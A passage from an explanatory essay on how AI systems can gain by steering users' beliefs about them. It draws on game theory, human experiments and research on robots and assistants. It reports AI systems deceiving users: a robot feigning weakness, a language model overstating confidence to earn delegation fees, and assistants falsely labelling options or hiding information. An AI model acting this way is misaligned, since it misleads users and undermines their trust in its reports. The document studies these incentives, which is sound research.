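That is 0.20 against 0.28, so this condition holds too. (Crawford also compares the share of believers with 1/(1 + *a*), but in this case the comparison only settles what the sender would have done after sending the other message.)

The sophisticated receiver knows that the message may be a trick, but she accepts a small loss to a few clever senders to avoid a larger loss to the many simple ones. Her average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.28 for an inverter and 1.04 for a believer. In the standard equilibrium everyone would lose 0.58, so the believers bear nearly all of the loss from deception.

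The same arithmetic explains why the Allies didn't attack Calais. Only believers would have fallen for a feint at Normandy, and the larger prize at Calais doesn't make up for the lost 40%. It would in a more trusting population. If believers stay three times as common as inverters, the sophisticated sender switches to the larger prize once believers exceed about 58% of receivers. Crawford thinks that much trust is less realistic in a wartime enemy, but it seems realistic for people asking an AI assistant for the date of a treaty.

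### More depth does not steadily mean more lies

In Crawford's table, senders at odd levels lie and senders at even levels tell the truth. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to believe the opposite of what she hears, so telling the truth misleads her. Crawford's example comes from the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Cao Cao, fleeing after a defeat, can take an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits and lights campfires on the Huarong Road. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff and chooses that road, where Kongming catches him.

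Counting false statements would therefore miss Kongming's deception. But a truthful level-2 sender does no harm to a believer, who defends the right place. In this game, a sender who is two steps ahead of the receiver does no better than one who misjudges her. The level-2 sender earns 1.4 against an inverter and nothing against a believer, while a level-1 liar does the reverse. Crawford (2005) warns in an earlier lecture, *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, that being too sophisticated can be just as bad as being too unsophisticated. The sophisticated sender does well because it knows how common each type is, and an AI could learn this by observing many users, without reasoning deeply.

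The alternation depends on there being only two messages. When the sender reports a number on a scale and wants the receiver to overestimate it, the exaggeration grows with each level until the reports reach the top of the scale. A level-1 sender inflates the number, the level-1 receiver adjusts it back down, and the level-2 sender inflates it twice as much to compensate. An assistant choosing how confident to sound has something closer to a scale than a pair of messages, so deeper reasoning might well make its tone less honest.

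### When the gain disappears

Suppose the share of sophisticated senders in the worked case rises from 20% to 40%, with liars at 45% and truth-tellers at 15%. The condition on senders then fails, because 0.40 is more than 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21. A sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" would rather defend Normandy, so the trick no longer works reliably.

Sophisticated players on both sides then have to be unpredictable. The senders use the old plan about half the time, and otherwise say "Normandy" and attack Calais. Sophisticated receivers who hear "Calais" defend Normandy 55% of the time. Each plan then earns the sender 0.63, the same as an ordinary liar earns.

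The gain disappears if the senders are 60% sophisticated players, 30% liars and 10% truth-tellers, and the receivers are 60% sophisticated players, 30% believers and 10% inverters. Every sender then averages 0.58, the same as if nobody had sent a message. Every receiver loses an average of 0.58, including the believers, who lost 1.04 before. The sophisticated players randomise, which cancels the gains from fooling the others, so believers benefit from playing alongside people much more suspicious than themselves.

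The advantage does not disappear if only the senders become sophisticated. If 60% of receivers are believers, 20% are inverters and 20% are sophisticated, a sophisticated sender can say "Normandy", attack Calais and earn 1.4 × 0.60 = 0.84, however many other senders do the same. Crawford suggests that sophisticated types would spread because they earn more, until the advantage was gone. That may be too hopeful for AI, since a developer can change how an assistant behaves towards all its users in one update, while people learn slowly and one at a time.

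### What happens in the laboratory

In Crawford's model, a deeper reasoner can gain by misleading a shallower one, given the right mix of people. Economists have tested similar games on real people, mostly with a sender who knows a number and a receiver who has to guess it.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, told one player, the sender, a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender reported a number to another player, the receiver, who then picked an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the secret number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded it by a known amount *d*. The players, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw the payoffs for both sides and never met the same partner twice.

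When *d* was 4, equilibrium theory predicted that messages would carry no information and that receivers would always choose 5. But the correlation was 0.39 between the secret number and the message, and 0.54 between the message and the receiver's action. Senders revealed more than the theory predicted, and receivers trusted them more. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5, and receivers averaged 65.8 instead of 71.6. The theory did correctly predict that messages would become less informative as *d* grew.

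Both players did badly if the action was far from the secret number, so their interests overlapped more than those of the Allies and the Germans. Even so, receivers did worse by listening to the messages than if they had ignored them. The messages contained useful information, but receivers on average took them too literally to benefit from it.

*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) reports a similar game, played by 60 students at the California Institute of Technology with numbers from 1 to 5. The sender wanted the receiver's action to be 0, 1 or 2 higher than the true number. When the gap was 0, the sender had no reason to exaggerate, and almost all senders told the truth and receivers were right to believe them. When the gap was 2, the theory again predicted that messages would carry no information, but the correlations were around 0.3.

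Both studies sorted players by the rule they followed most closely. The table also gives the points that Cai and Wang calculated for someone who followed each rule against the actual participants when *d* was 4.

| Rule | Senders (Cai and Wang) | Points | Receivers (Cai and Wang) | Points | Senders (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: truthful or believing | 6% | 22.8 | 9% | 58.2 | 18% |
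| Level 1 | 25% | 46.1 | 9% | 71.9 | 25% |
| Level 2 | 31% | 48.7 | 34% | 71.6 | 25% |
| Equilibrium | not separable | – | same as level 2 | 71.6 | 18% |
| Sophisticated | 13% | 50.3 | 28% | 76.6 | 14% |
| Unclassified | 25% | – | 19% | – | – |

Against these receivers, a sender gained about 23 points from the first step of reasoning and only about four more from all further steps. Most of the gain from misleading people came from expecting them to believe the message. Receivers earned 13 points less by believing the message than by ignoring it and always choosing 5.

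The shares for the higher levels are less certain than they look, because level-2 and sophisticated senders in Cai and Wang's game differ only in what they say when the secret number is 1. Wang and colleagues also tracked the eyes of some senders, so their classification rests on more than choices. Level-1 senders tended to look at the payoffs for the true number and for the action they wanted, and level-2 senders looked one step further along. This is fairly good evidence that the levels describe how people think, although it comes from only ten senders.

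The same data may help explain why people were so truthful. Senders looked at the payoffs for the true number about five times as long as at those for any other number. This suggests that they struggled to imagine not knowing the true number. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which fits either guilt or mental effort. But senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs lied by 0.88 points on average, compared with 0.71 for those who looked less, so guilt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If lying is rare partly because people find it hard, an AI that finds it easy might lie more than these students did.

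Receivers' trust had little to do with respect for experts. When Cai and Wang gave senders information that was right only about nine times in ten, receivers relied on the messages about as much as before. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that Taiwanese participants also told more of the truth than theory predicts. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes this as one of the settled patterns of 25 years of such experiments, with senders naively exaggerating the truth.

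### From strangers to a long relation with an assistant

These games were between strangers, but someone may use the same assistant every day for years. There are good reasons to expect less deception in that case. People tend to play as equilibrium predicts once they have enough experience of similar games, as in Crawford's example of professional tennis. Cai and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which receivers met the same opponents repeatedly, saw a summary of how other pairs had played, and became less gullible over 60 rounds.

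Repetition can also make senders more honest. When Wang and colleagues had the same pairs play together throughout, about a third of senders simply told the truth, compared with 18% among strangers. They also made the game easier to follow, so repetition may not explain the whole difference, but a sender who will need the receiver's trust again has an obvious reason to protect it. An assistant's interests also usually overlap with its user's far more than the Allies' did with the Germans'. In these experiments, senders nearly always told the truth when their interests fully matched the receiver's.

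On the other hand, the participants had advantages that most users lack. They knew exactly what the sender wanted, and in Cai and Wang's experiment they learned the true number after every round, yet 31 rounds produced no clear improvement. A user who accepts a wrong date for a treaty may never find out that it was wrong, so she has much less to learn from. Competition between senders may not protect her either. Minozzi and Woon (2016) found in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* that exaggeration increased over time in an experiment with two rival senders.

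The user also sees only one assistant and her own conversations with it, while its developer can train it on the reactions of a great many people. Even if the assistant knows nothing about a new user, it can start with a good estimate of how many people like her will believe a confident sentence. Crawford's sophisticated sender is so successful because it has this kind of estimate.

A long record of honesty is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. In a 1985 model by the economist Joel Sobel, as Crawford summarises it, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do too until a lie is worth more to them than the reputation they would lose. So a user who checks an assistant's answers to a hundred minor questions and finds them all correct still can't tell from those answers whether it is a friend or an enemy.

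## When modelling the user's view of the AI gives it a reason to change that view

An AI can have a reason to change what its user believes about it whether or not its goals match hers. If a distrustful user trusted her assistant more, a reliable assistant could help her more, and an assistant that earns a point for every unchecked answer would score higher. Whether an AI has a reason to steer its user depends on how its actions affect her belief, how that belief affects what she does, and how much her actions advance the AI's goals.

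### From the AI's action to its payoff

Let *x* be the AI's action, for example how sure it sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. The action changes *b*, the user's belief about how likely the assistant is to know the answer. Her belief changes *u*, her chance of accepting the answer unchecked, and this changes *V*, the AI's payoff. The action can also affect the payoff directly, for instance if longer answers cost more to produce. By the chain rule of calculus, the total effect is:

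dV/dx = ∂V/∂x + (db/dx) × (du/db) × (∂V/∂u)

The first term is the direct effect, which would remain even if the user drew no conclusions from what the AI did. The product is the gain from steering. Suppose that sounding fully sure rather than fully unsure raises her belief by 40 percentage points, that each of those makes her two percentage points more likely to accept the answer, and that each accepted answer earns the AI a reward of 1. The gain from steering is then 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8 per answer.

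Because the three sensitivities multiply, the gain is zero if any of them is zero. A user who has learned to ignore tone doesn't change her belief when the assistant sounds sure. A user whose employer makes her check every date may change her belief, but not what she does. If the developers score the assistant against an answer key, her trust doesn't raise its score. In each case, the assistant has no reason to steer her, however well it models her.

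When the AI chooses between a few distinct options, differences replace the derivatives. A belief may have to cross a threshold before the user acts differently. For example, a slightly firmer tone might have no effect, while a much firmer one might stop her from checking.

An AI that plans how to steer a user's view of it also needs a rough idea of what the user believes now. In the avatar experiment by Brooks and Szafir, a program tried to infer from each path which of the four kinds of robot the person thought she was facing. It was right 45.2% of the time, against 25% by chance. Most of its mistakes involved confusing beliefs that call for similar movements. People can safely pass close to a robot that stands still or heads for a fixed spot, but not to one that moves at random or chases them. Such mistakes hardly matter if the AI only has to predict what the person will do in this situation.

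The product determines which way the AI has reason to push the user's belief, which may be toward the truth or away from it. If the AI and the user want the same outcome, and she acts best when her belief is accurate, the AI generally has nothing to gain by misleading her (formal results for shared goals add some conditions). The AI can gain by misleading her if their goals differ, or if their goals agree but she responds badly to the truth, for example by ignoring good advice whenever the AI admits a slight doubt.

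### A robot that carries one plate

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a game in which a robot and a person set a table in two trips. On each trip, only one of them can carry plates, and can bring at most two. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Each also loses points for the effort of carrying. The penalty for bringing *n* plates on a trip is 0.2 × *n*² for the robot and 0.25 × *n*² for the person. The robot knows both penalties, and the person knows only her own.

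If she knew the robot's cost too, the robot would bring two plates on each trip, because a two-plate trip is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points to it and a one-plate trip only 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The robot would end with 2.4 points and the person, who would carry nothing, with 4.

A trusting user doesn't know the robot's cost, but she assumes that the robot acts exactly as it would if she knew the cost. When it brings a single plate, she works out which costs would make one plate the best load. For a robot with cost *c*, two plates are worth 2 − 4*c* and one plate is worth 1 − *c*. Two are better than one if *c* is below 1/3, and one is better than none if *c* is below 1, so she concludes that the robot's cost lies between 1/3 and 1. If she first thought all costs from 0 to 1.5 were equally likely, her average estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true cost.

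She therefore takes over and brings two plates on the second trip. The table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and she gets 3 − 1 = 2.

The robot directly loses 0.4 points on the first trip by carrying less than it should. On the second trip, it gets 2 points for doing nothing instead of 1.2 for carrying two plates, so steering her belief gains it 0.8. If there were no second trip, her belief could not affect anything she did, and the robot would bring two plates.

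The result depends partly on a convention about who carries the plates. The person gets 2 − 1 = 1 point if she brings two plates, and the same 1 point if she waits and a reluctant robot brings one. Losey and Sadigh assume that both players settle on the same solution, in which the robot carries when both costs are below 1/3 and the person takes over once she thinks the robot's cost is above 1/3.

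When the user trusts the robot, the game becomes an ordinary planning problem in which her belief is another quantity the robot's actions can change, like the number of plates on the table. A planner that maximises the robot's own payoff therefore finds the deceptive strategy, even though nobody programmed the robot to deceive.

### What a fully rational user changes

A fully rational user knows that the robot takes her beliefs into account. When it brings one plate, she considers which robots would gain by doing so, including those that are only pretending to be weak. A robot with cost *c* gets 4 − 8*c* by bringing two plates twice, and 3 − *c* by bringing one plate and leaving the next load to her. Bringing one plate is better for the robot whenever *c* is above 1/7, so she can infer only that the cost is between 1/7 and 1.

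Her next step depends on what she believed beforehand. If she thought all costs up to 1.5 equally likely, her average estimate is now 4/7. That is below the trusting user's 2/3 but still above 1/3, so she carries the plates anyway. If she was already fairly confident that the cost was low, one plate is not enough to raise her estimate above 1/3. The trick would fail, so the robot brings all four plates.

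| User | Belief beforehand | Her estimate of the robot's cost | Plates brought by robot, by her | Robot's points | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost | – | 0.20 | 4, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | vague | 0.67 | 1, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | cost probably low | 0.43 | 1, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | vague | 0.57 | 1, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | cost probably low | 0.22 | 4, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

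Both users with vague beliefs lose two points, but only the trusting one is mistaken about how robots behave. She thinks that no robot with a cost below 1/3 would bring just one plate, but two in nine of the robots that do so have costs that low. The rational user knows these odds, and her belief is well calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match the actual frequencies. She still loses points because strong and weak robots both bring one plate, so she cannot tell them apart, and the odds favour treating the robot as weak.

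By the strict definition of manipulation, the robot manipulates the trusting user but arguably not the rational one, because she understands how it is influencing her. Still, it has an incentive to manipulate both users, and both end up worse off. Teaching users to recognise a trick can therefore correct their beliefs without undoing their losses.

The same problem arises when an assistant reports how confident it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an assistant that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user hears how confident the assistant is, then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. She doesn't know how honest or capable the assistant is, and she sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

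Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck when the assistant failed after a confident report. The assistant could then overstate its confidence without damaging its reputation for honesty. It can also benefit from understating its confidence, because the user won't see it fail at a task she does herself.

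They then gave a language model the assistant's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that reports like these destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who understood the model's habits could recover some of this, but 71% of the loss, or nearly half of the possible gains, would remain. She can discount reports of high confidence, but she can't tell from them which tasks the assistant will probably fail. The percentages depend on the payoffs assumed in the calculation, but this reason for the loss does not.

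### Ten people and a pendulum

Losey and Sadigh also tried misleading actions on real people. Ten volunteers used a keyboard to keep a simulated pendulum upright on a moving cart, while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. The robot's objective was to keep the pendulum upright and to make the person do more of the balancing. This is useful in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's help.

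Each volunteer did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that began by unbalancing the pendulum. With the second robot, people were active more of the time, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, not a significant difference).

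Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot successfully misled its users, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A pendulum that starts to fall needs more attention regardless of what the user believes about the robot, so the extra effort may not have come from a changed belief. One of the two survey statements behind the 3.45, that the robot had a different objective from the participant's, was partly true. The robot also followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting-user model and did not track what each person believed. The study does show that people can feel sure they understand a robot while misjudging its objective.

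Misleading someone does not always harm them. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and each tried to save effort. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that it was reluctant to help, so she took over. Both did better than when the robot simply pushed. She had initially underestimated how much weight the robot gave to its own effort by a factor of about fifty, so its exaggerated reluctance may have made her estimate more accurate overall.

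When the simulated person never learned from the robot's behaviour, the same tactic could leave the robot worse off. A robot that wrongly expected her to learn still pulled the table the wrong way, but this did not change her belief.

### A learner that corrects its teacher

An AI can use the same kind of model to correct a person's mistaken beliefs about the AI. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a program that learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher and keeps track of what she thinks it has learned. The rule might be that red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. The teacher places one card at a time, the program comments on what it has learned, and she ends the session when she thinks it has learned the rule.

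Teachers in this task tend to choose examples that resemble the rule and neglect those that would exclude other rules. Someone teaching a rule about colours may keep placing red and blue cards and leave out the cards that would show that shape doesn't matter. She may then believe that the program has learned the rule when it still has several candidate rules. The program compares her choices with how various biased and unbiased teachers would behave. When it detects a gap between what it has learned and what she probably thinks it has learned, it tells her. For instance, it might say that she seems to want it to sort by shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

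Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught three learners, in varying order. One learner had the second-order model, while the other two had no model of the teacher and could only report how confident they were about parts of the rule. To keep the amount of feedback similar, one of these two gave a second confidence report whenever the second-order model would have produced feedback, and the other did so at random moments. Teachers could earn up to a dollar extra by ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

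The main measure was how informative each chosen card was compared with the best card available at that point. After two-part comments, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others. The comparison with the learner that spoke up at random left out the first rounds, when useful cards are easy to find. After single comments, the second-order learner did better than the random one but not detectably better than the one that copied its timing. Good timing therefore seems to help by itself, and telling the teacher about her mistake helps further.

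Other results were weaker. Teachers placed fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the one that copied its timing, but the overall test across all three learners missed the usual threshold for significance. The same was true of attempts to end the session too early. Callaghan and colleagues found no significant difference in how long teachers thought about each card, how long the sessions lasted, or how many cards they placed after the learner had identified the rule.

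People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful than that of the other learners (3.62 against 3.14 for each). They were not significantly more confident in the second-order learner, and did not find it more pleasant or easier to teach. Many wrote that they could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to bring out larger differences. Still, the program improved people's teaching without most of them noticing.

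### One model, two uses

The learner and the plate-carrying robot each estimate what a person believes about them, predict what she will do as a result, and choose actions partly for their effect on that belief. If the plate-carrying robot maximised the person's payoff instead of its own, it would bring two plates on both trips, using the same model of her. It would also do so if it maximised the sum of their points, because honest carrying yields 6.4 in total and the trick only 4.8.

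In these examples, whether the use is harmful or helpful depends on the AI's objective, not on the user's awareness. Many of the card teachers didn't notice that one learner was influencing them more effectively, and the pendulum players felt they understood a robot they had partly misread. An AI will correct a person's mistakes if it gains when she knows the truth, but will encourage them if it gains from her being wrong.

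This suggests that giving the AI the user's goals would be enough to keep it honest, but the argument relies on her acting well when she knows the truth.

### Shared goals and a user who responds badly

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans for danger and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The goal for both is to finish quickly without the person getting hurt. The person's trust in the robot rises when its advice is right and falls twice as fast when its advice is wrong.

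In one version, a person who distrusts the robot ignores its advice and uses her own judgement. In another, she does the opposite of what it recommends. Psychologists have reported this kind of reverse psychology between people, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether it happens with robots.

In a simplified case, suppose the robot always knows the right choice, and the person follows its advice with probability *T* and otherwise does the opposite. Honest advice then leads to the right choice with probability *T*, and false advice does so with probability 1 − *T*. The robot can give whichever advice is more likely to work. It does worst when *T* is one half, because it can't predict whether she will follow its advice, and it does equally well with complete trust and complete distrust.

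If she instead falls back on her own judgement, which is right with probability *q*, honest advice succeeds with probability *T* + (1 − *T*)*q*. False advice succeeds with probability (1 − *T*)*q*, which is never higher. More trust makes honest advice more likely to succeed as long as her own judgement is imperfect, so the robot has no reason to mislead her or to lose her trust.

The simulations gave the same result. When the robot assumed that a person who distrusted it would do the opposite of its advice, and her trust was middling or low, it gave bad advice to lower her trust further. With a person who merely ignored advice she distrusted, the robot gave honest advice. The robot's objective was the same in both versions, and only the person's response to distrust differed.

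Misleading her also served their shared goal, at least in the short run. When the robot was accurate and a distrustful person really did the opposite of what the robot recommended, the average mission score was −768 (closer to zero is better). Guo and colleagues then added a reward for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on. The robot became honest in most situations when several sites remained to be searched, but not at the last site, and the average score fell to −833. When the person started out fairly trusting, the extra reward made almost no difference to the score.

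The robot could be wrong about her, however. If it expected her to do the opposite but she only ignored it, the score was −809, compared with −711 for a robot that predicted her correctly. Guo and colleagues also warn that people may eventually stop using a robot that lowers their trust.

Experiments show that a distorted picture of an AI can help people. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge things like the period of a painting or whether a comment was sarcastic, then showed them advice and let them revise their answers. (The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants.) People changed their answers only about half the time, although the advice was usually better than their first guess. The researchers therefore trained a model of how people use advice and used it to calculate how far to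 exaggerate the confidence stated with the advice.

When the AI showed exaggerated confidence, people's final answers improved on nearly all of the four tasks. In a second test with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on recognising cities. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI "can mislead the user" and say that the method is not ready for practical use. The participants never found out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people who used an AI over many trials learned to correct for overstated, understated and even reversed confidence, so the benefit of exaggeration might well fade.

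A different bias can make understatement more helpful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw its predictions with suitably high confidence, some with much lower confidence, and some saw no probabilities.

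Most of the novices had been far too sure of their own judgements. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had been shown understated AI confidence were better calibrated than before. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect, but their accuracy improved no more than the others' did. An AI that aimed to improve its users' judgement would have had a reason to understate its confidence, though the AI in this experiment did not choose how to present itself.

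If nobody tells the user that an AI is doing this on purpose, it counts as manipulation under the strict definition, as the tutor's staged doubts do.

Even an unbiased user may not learn the truth from an AI that shares her goals, because telling her can take effort. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) studied robots that could do either all or only part of a task, with partners who did not know which kind they had. When interactions were short or the person learned slowly, the best plan was often for both kinds to behave identically, because showing what a robot could do would have used up moves that the team needed for the task.

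In one of their studies, 13 people built towers of blocks with a robot arm. They scored higher with a robot that hid its ability than with one that did not, and on average did not clearly prefer either. But the robot's predictability may have helped more than hiding its ability did. The team gained points when both partners chose the same kind of block, and the robot that hid its ability was easier to match because it always chose in the same way.

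A biased user with shared goals does not always give the AI a reason to mislead her. The card teachers were also biased and wanted the same thing as the learner, which helped them by telling the truth, because it could explain what they had overlooked. The robot that Guo and colleagues simulated could only recommend wearing the gear or not wearing it, so it couldn't tell a distrustful person that doing the opposite was a mistake. However, the learner couldn't make false statements, because Callaghan and colleagues had tied its expressions of confidence to what it had inferred. Their experiment therefore can't show whether it would have stayed honest if a lie had made people teach better.

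## Whether sharing the human's goal removes the incentive

An AI that shares its user's goal can still gain by misleading her, as the simulated robot did when it gave bad advice to a partner who did the opposite of what it said. Researchers have mostly used assistance games to study how far this problem extends. In these games, a human and an AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it.

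### One reward for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game of that name. The game begins with a randomly drawn state of the world and a randomly drawn parameter θ (theta), which represents what the human wants and stays fixed throughout. The human sees θ, while the AI, which the paper calls the robot, knows only how likely each value is. In every round both players see the state, act, and receive a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ. The robot learns about θ by watching what the human does.

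An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers what people want from what they do, but it assumes that they act as if no robot were involved. In an assistance game, acting that way can be a mistake. Suppose a human and a robot make office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

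If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers that she probably values staples much more, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in equilibrium she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

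Nobody has to tell her to teach or the robot to learn, because the shared reward makes both worthwhile. It seems to make honesty worthwhile too, by an argument with five premises:

1. The AI's payoff is the human's reward and nothing else.
2. What she wants is fixed, so the AI cannot raise the reward by changing it.
3. Her choices settle the outcome, and she chooses whatever is best given her beliefs.
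4. Someone who chooses in this way never does worse, on average, for having better information, since she could always ignore it.
5. Each player understands how the other acts.

If all five conditions hold, the AI can't gain by misleading the human. She would choose on worse information and do no better on average, and the AI's payoff would be the same as hers. The AI still has a reason to influence her beliefs, but only to make them more accurate.

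The partner who did the opposite of what the robot advised broke the third premise. The fifth premise is also hard to meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the best pair of strategies is the one the human and robot would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learned what she wanted. They call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality".

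*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this worry. It studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and learn separately. Its algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint plan would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. However, the human still has to follow an algorithm too, and real pairs may fall well short of the optimal pairs described in theorems.

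### Withholding information for her benefit

In the original game, everything except θ is visible to both players. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies a version in which each player sees only part of the world. An action by the assistant counts as observation interference if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. One signal carries more information than another if the human could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but could not produce the first from the second.

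An assistant that shares the human's goals often has no reason to interfere with what she sees. Suppose it installs software on a machine that keeps no record of errors, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a record, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns the record on before installing the software, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing the human can't see, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference.

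This changes when the assistant has private knowledge. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only delete entries from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a random pick from the full list works 40% of the time. If the assistant deletes the three incompatible ones, any pick works.

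Deleting entries leaves her with less information about what is available, so it is interference, and every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves it. Even if she doesn't understand what the assistant is doing and takes the list at face value, she installs a version that works, though she may believe that the other three don't exist.

The incentive disappears if the assistant can tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has a free and unlimited channel for messages to the human, some optimal pair of policies never interferes. But real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so they expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users. Assistants that search the web and return only a summary face a similar choice about what to leave out.

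An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose some computers have graphics processors (GPUs), while others rely on ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. Today she must choose between two CPU machines for a job, and choosing her preferred brand earns a reward of 1. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice will earn 10.

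If the assistant describes today's machines correctly, she picks her favourite brand and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about her GPU preference, so its later choice is a guess worth 5 on average, and the total is 6. If it falsely labels one of the machines as a GPU machine, her choice reveals her GPU preference, which matters more. She then gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is right, so the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

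A fully strategic user would make the false label unnecessary. She could choose the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", ignoring the brands. This also earns 10.5, but it relies on a code that she and the assistant are unlikely to have agreed on. Letting her state her preference is more realistic. Messages from the assistant alone don't help, because only she knows her preference, but Emmons and colleagues prove that no interference is needed once messages can go both ways. They accept that asking her is reasonable for a single decision, but think it would be cumbersome for an assistant that makes many. However, their example leaves out a drawback of the false label, which is that the user might discover it and stop using the assistant.

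An assistant may withhold details to make the human's choice easier. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error, Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). People in this model make more mistakes when options are close in value, and fewer when β is high.

Suppose she has to pick one of two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. With a manual, she would know which is better and by how much. With a short summary, she would know only which is better, so she would value that setting at 4, the average. If β is 1, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time when she thinks the difference is 1, 1.8% of the time when she thinks it is 4, and less than 0.1% of the time when she thinks it is 7. So she gets 3.862 on average with the manual and 3.928 with the summary.

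The gain is under 2%, and it comes entirely from the assumption that people are careless when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as longer and easier to misread, but its length does not enter the calculation. Messages would not remove this incentive, because neither side has private information. The incentive fades as she becomes more reliable, since the payoffs from both options then approach 4. If she is erratic enough, the manual becomes the better option. With β at 0.1, she earns about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary.

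In a simulation that combined private knowledge with human error, the human chose one of five products after seeing half of what determined each one's value. The assistant saw the other half for some products and could hide any of the five. When it saw nothing extra, each hidden product lowered the average reward. The more it saw, the more it gained by hiding products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, effectively making the choice itself.

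The false GPU label changes what she believes about computers rather than about the AI. But it works because she believes the AI labels machines to describe them, not to test her. Like the tutor's staged doubts, the label counts as manipulation under the strict definition, even though she ends up better off.

### What calibration asks of the user

Emmons and colleagues speak of interference rather than deception because they show that the human can form calibrated beliefs about the world even while the assistant interferes. This holds if she knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy, which specifies what it does in response to everything it might observe. The proof treats the assistant as part of her environment. She works out how likely each possible observation would be in each state of the world, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from what she observes.

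Suppose that half of all pairs of computers include one GPU machine, and that the assistant adds a false GPU label to one machine in each of the other pairs. The human then sees exactly one GPU label in every pair. If she knows the policy, she correctly gives the label a 50% chance of being true, but if she takes it at face value, she is certain of it and wrong half the time.

Even if she knows the policy, she can't tell which labels are false, just as the fully rational user in the plate-carrying game couldn't tell strong robots from weak ones.

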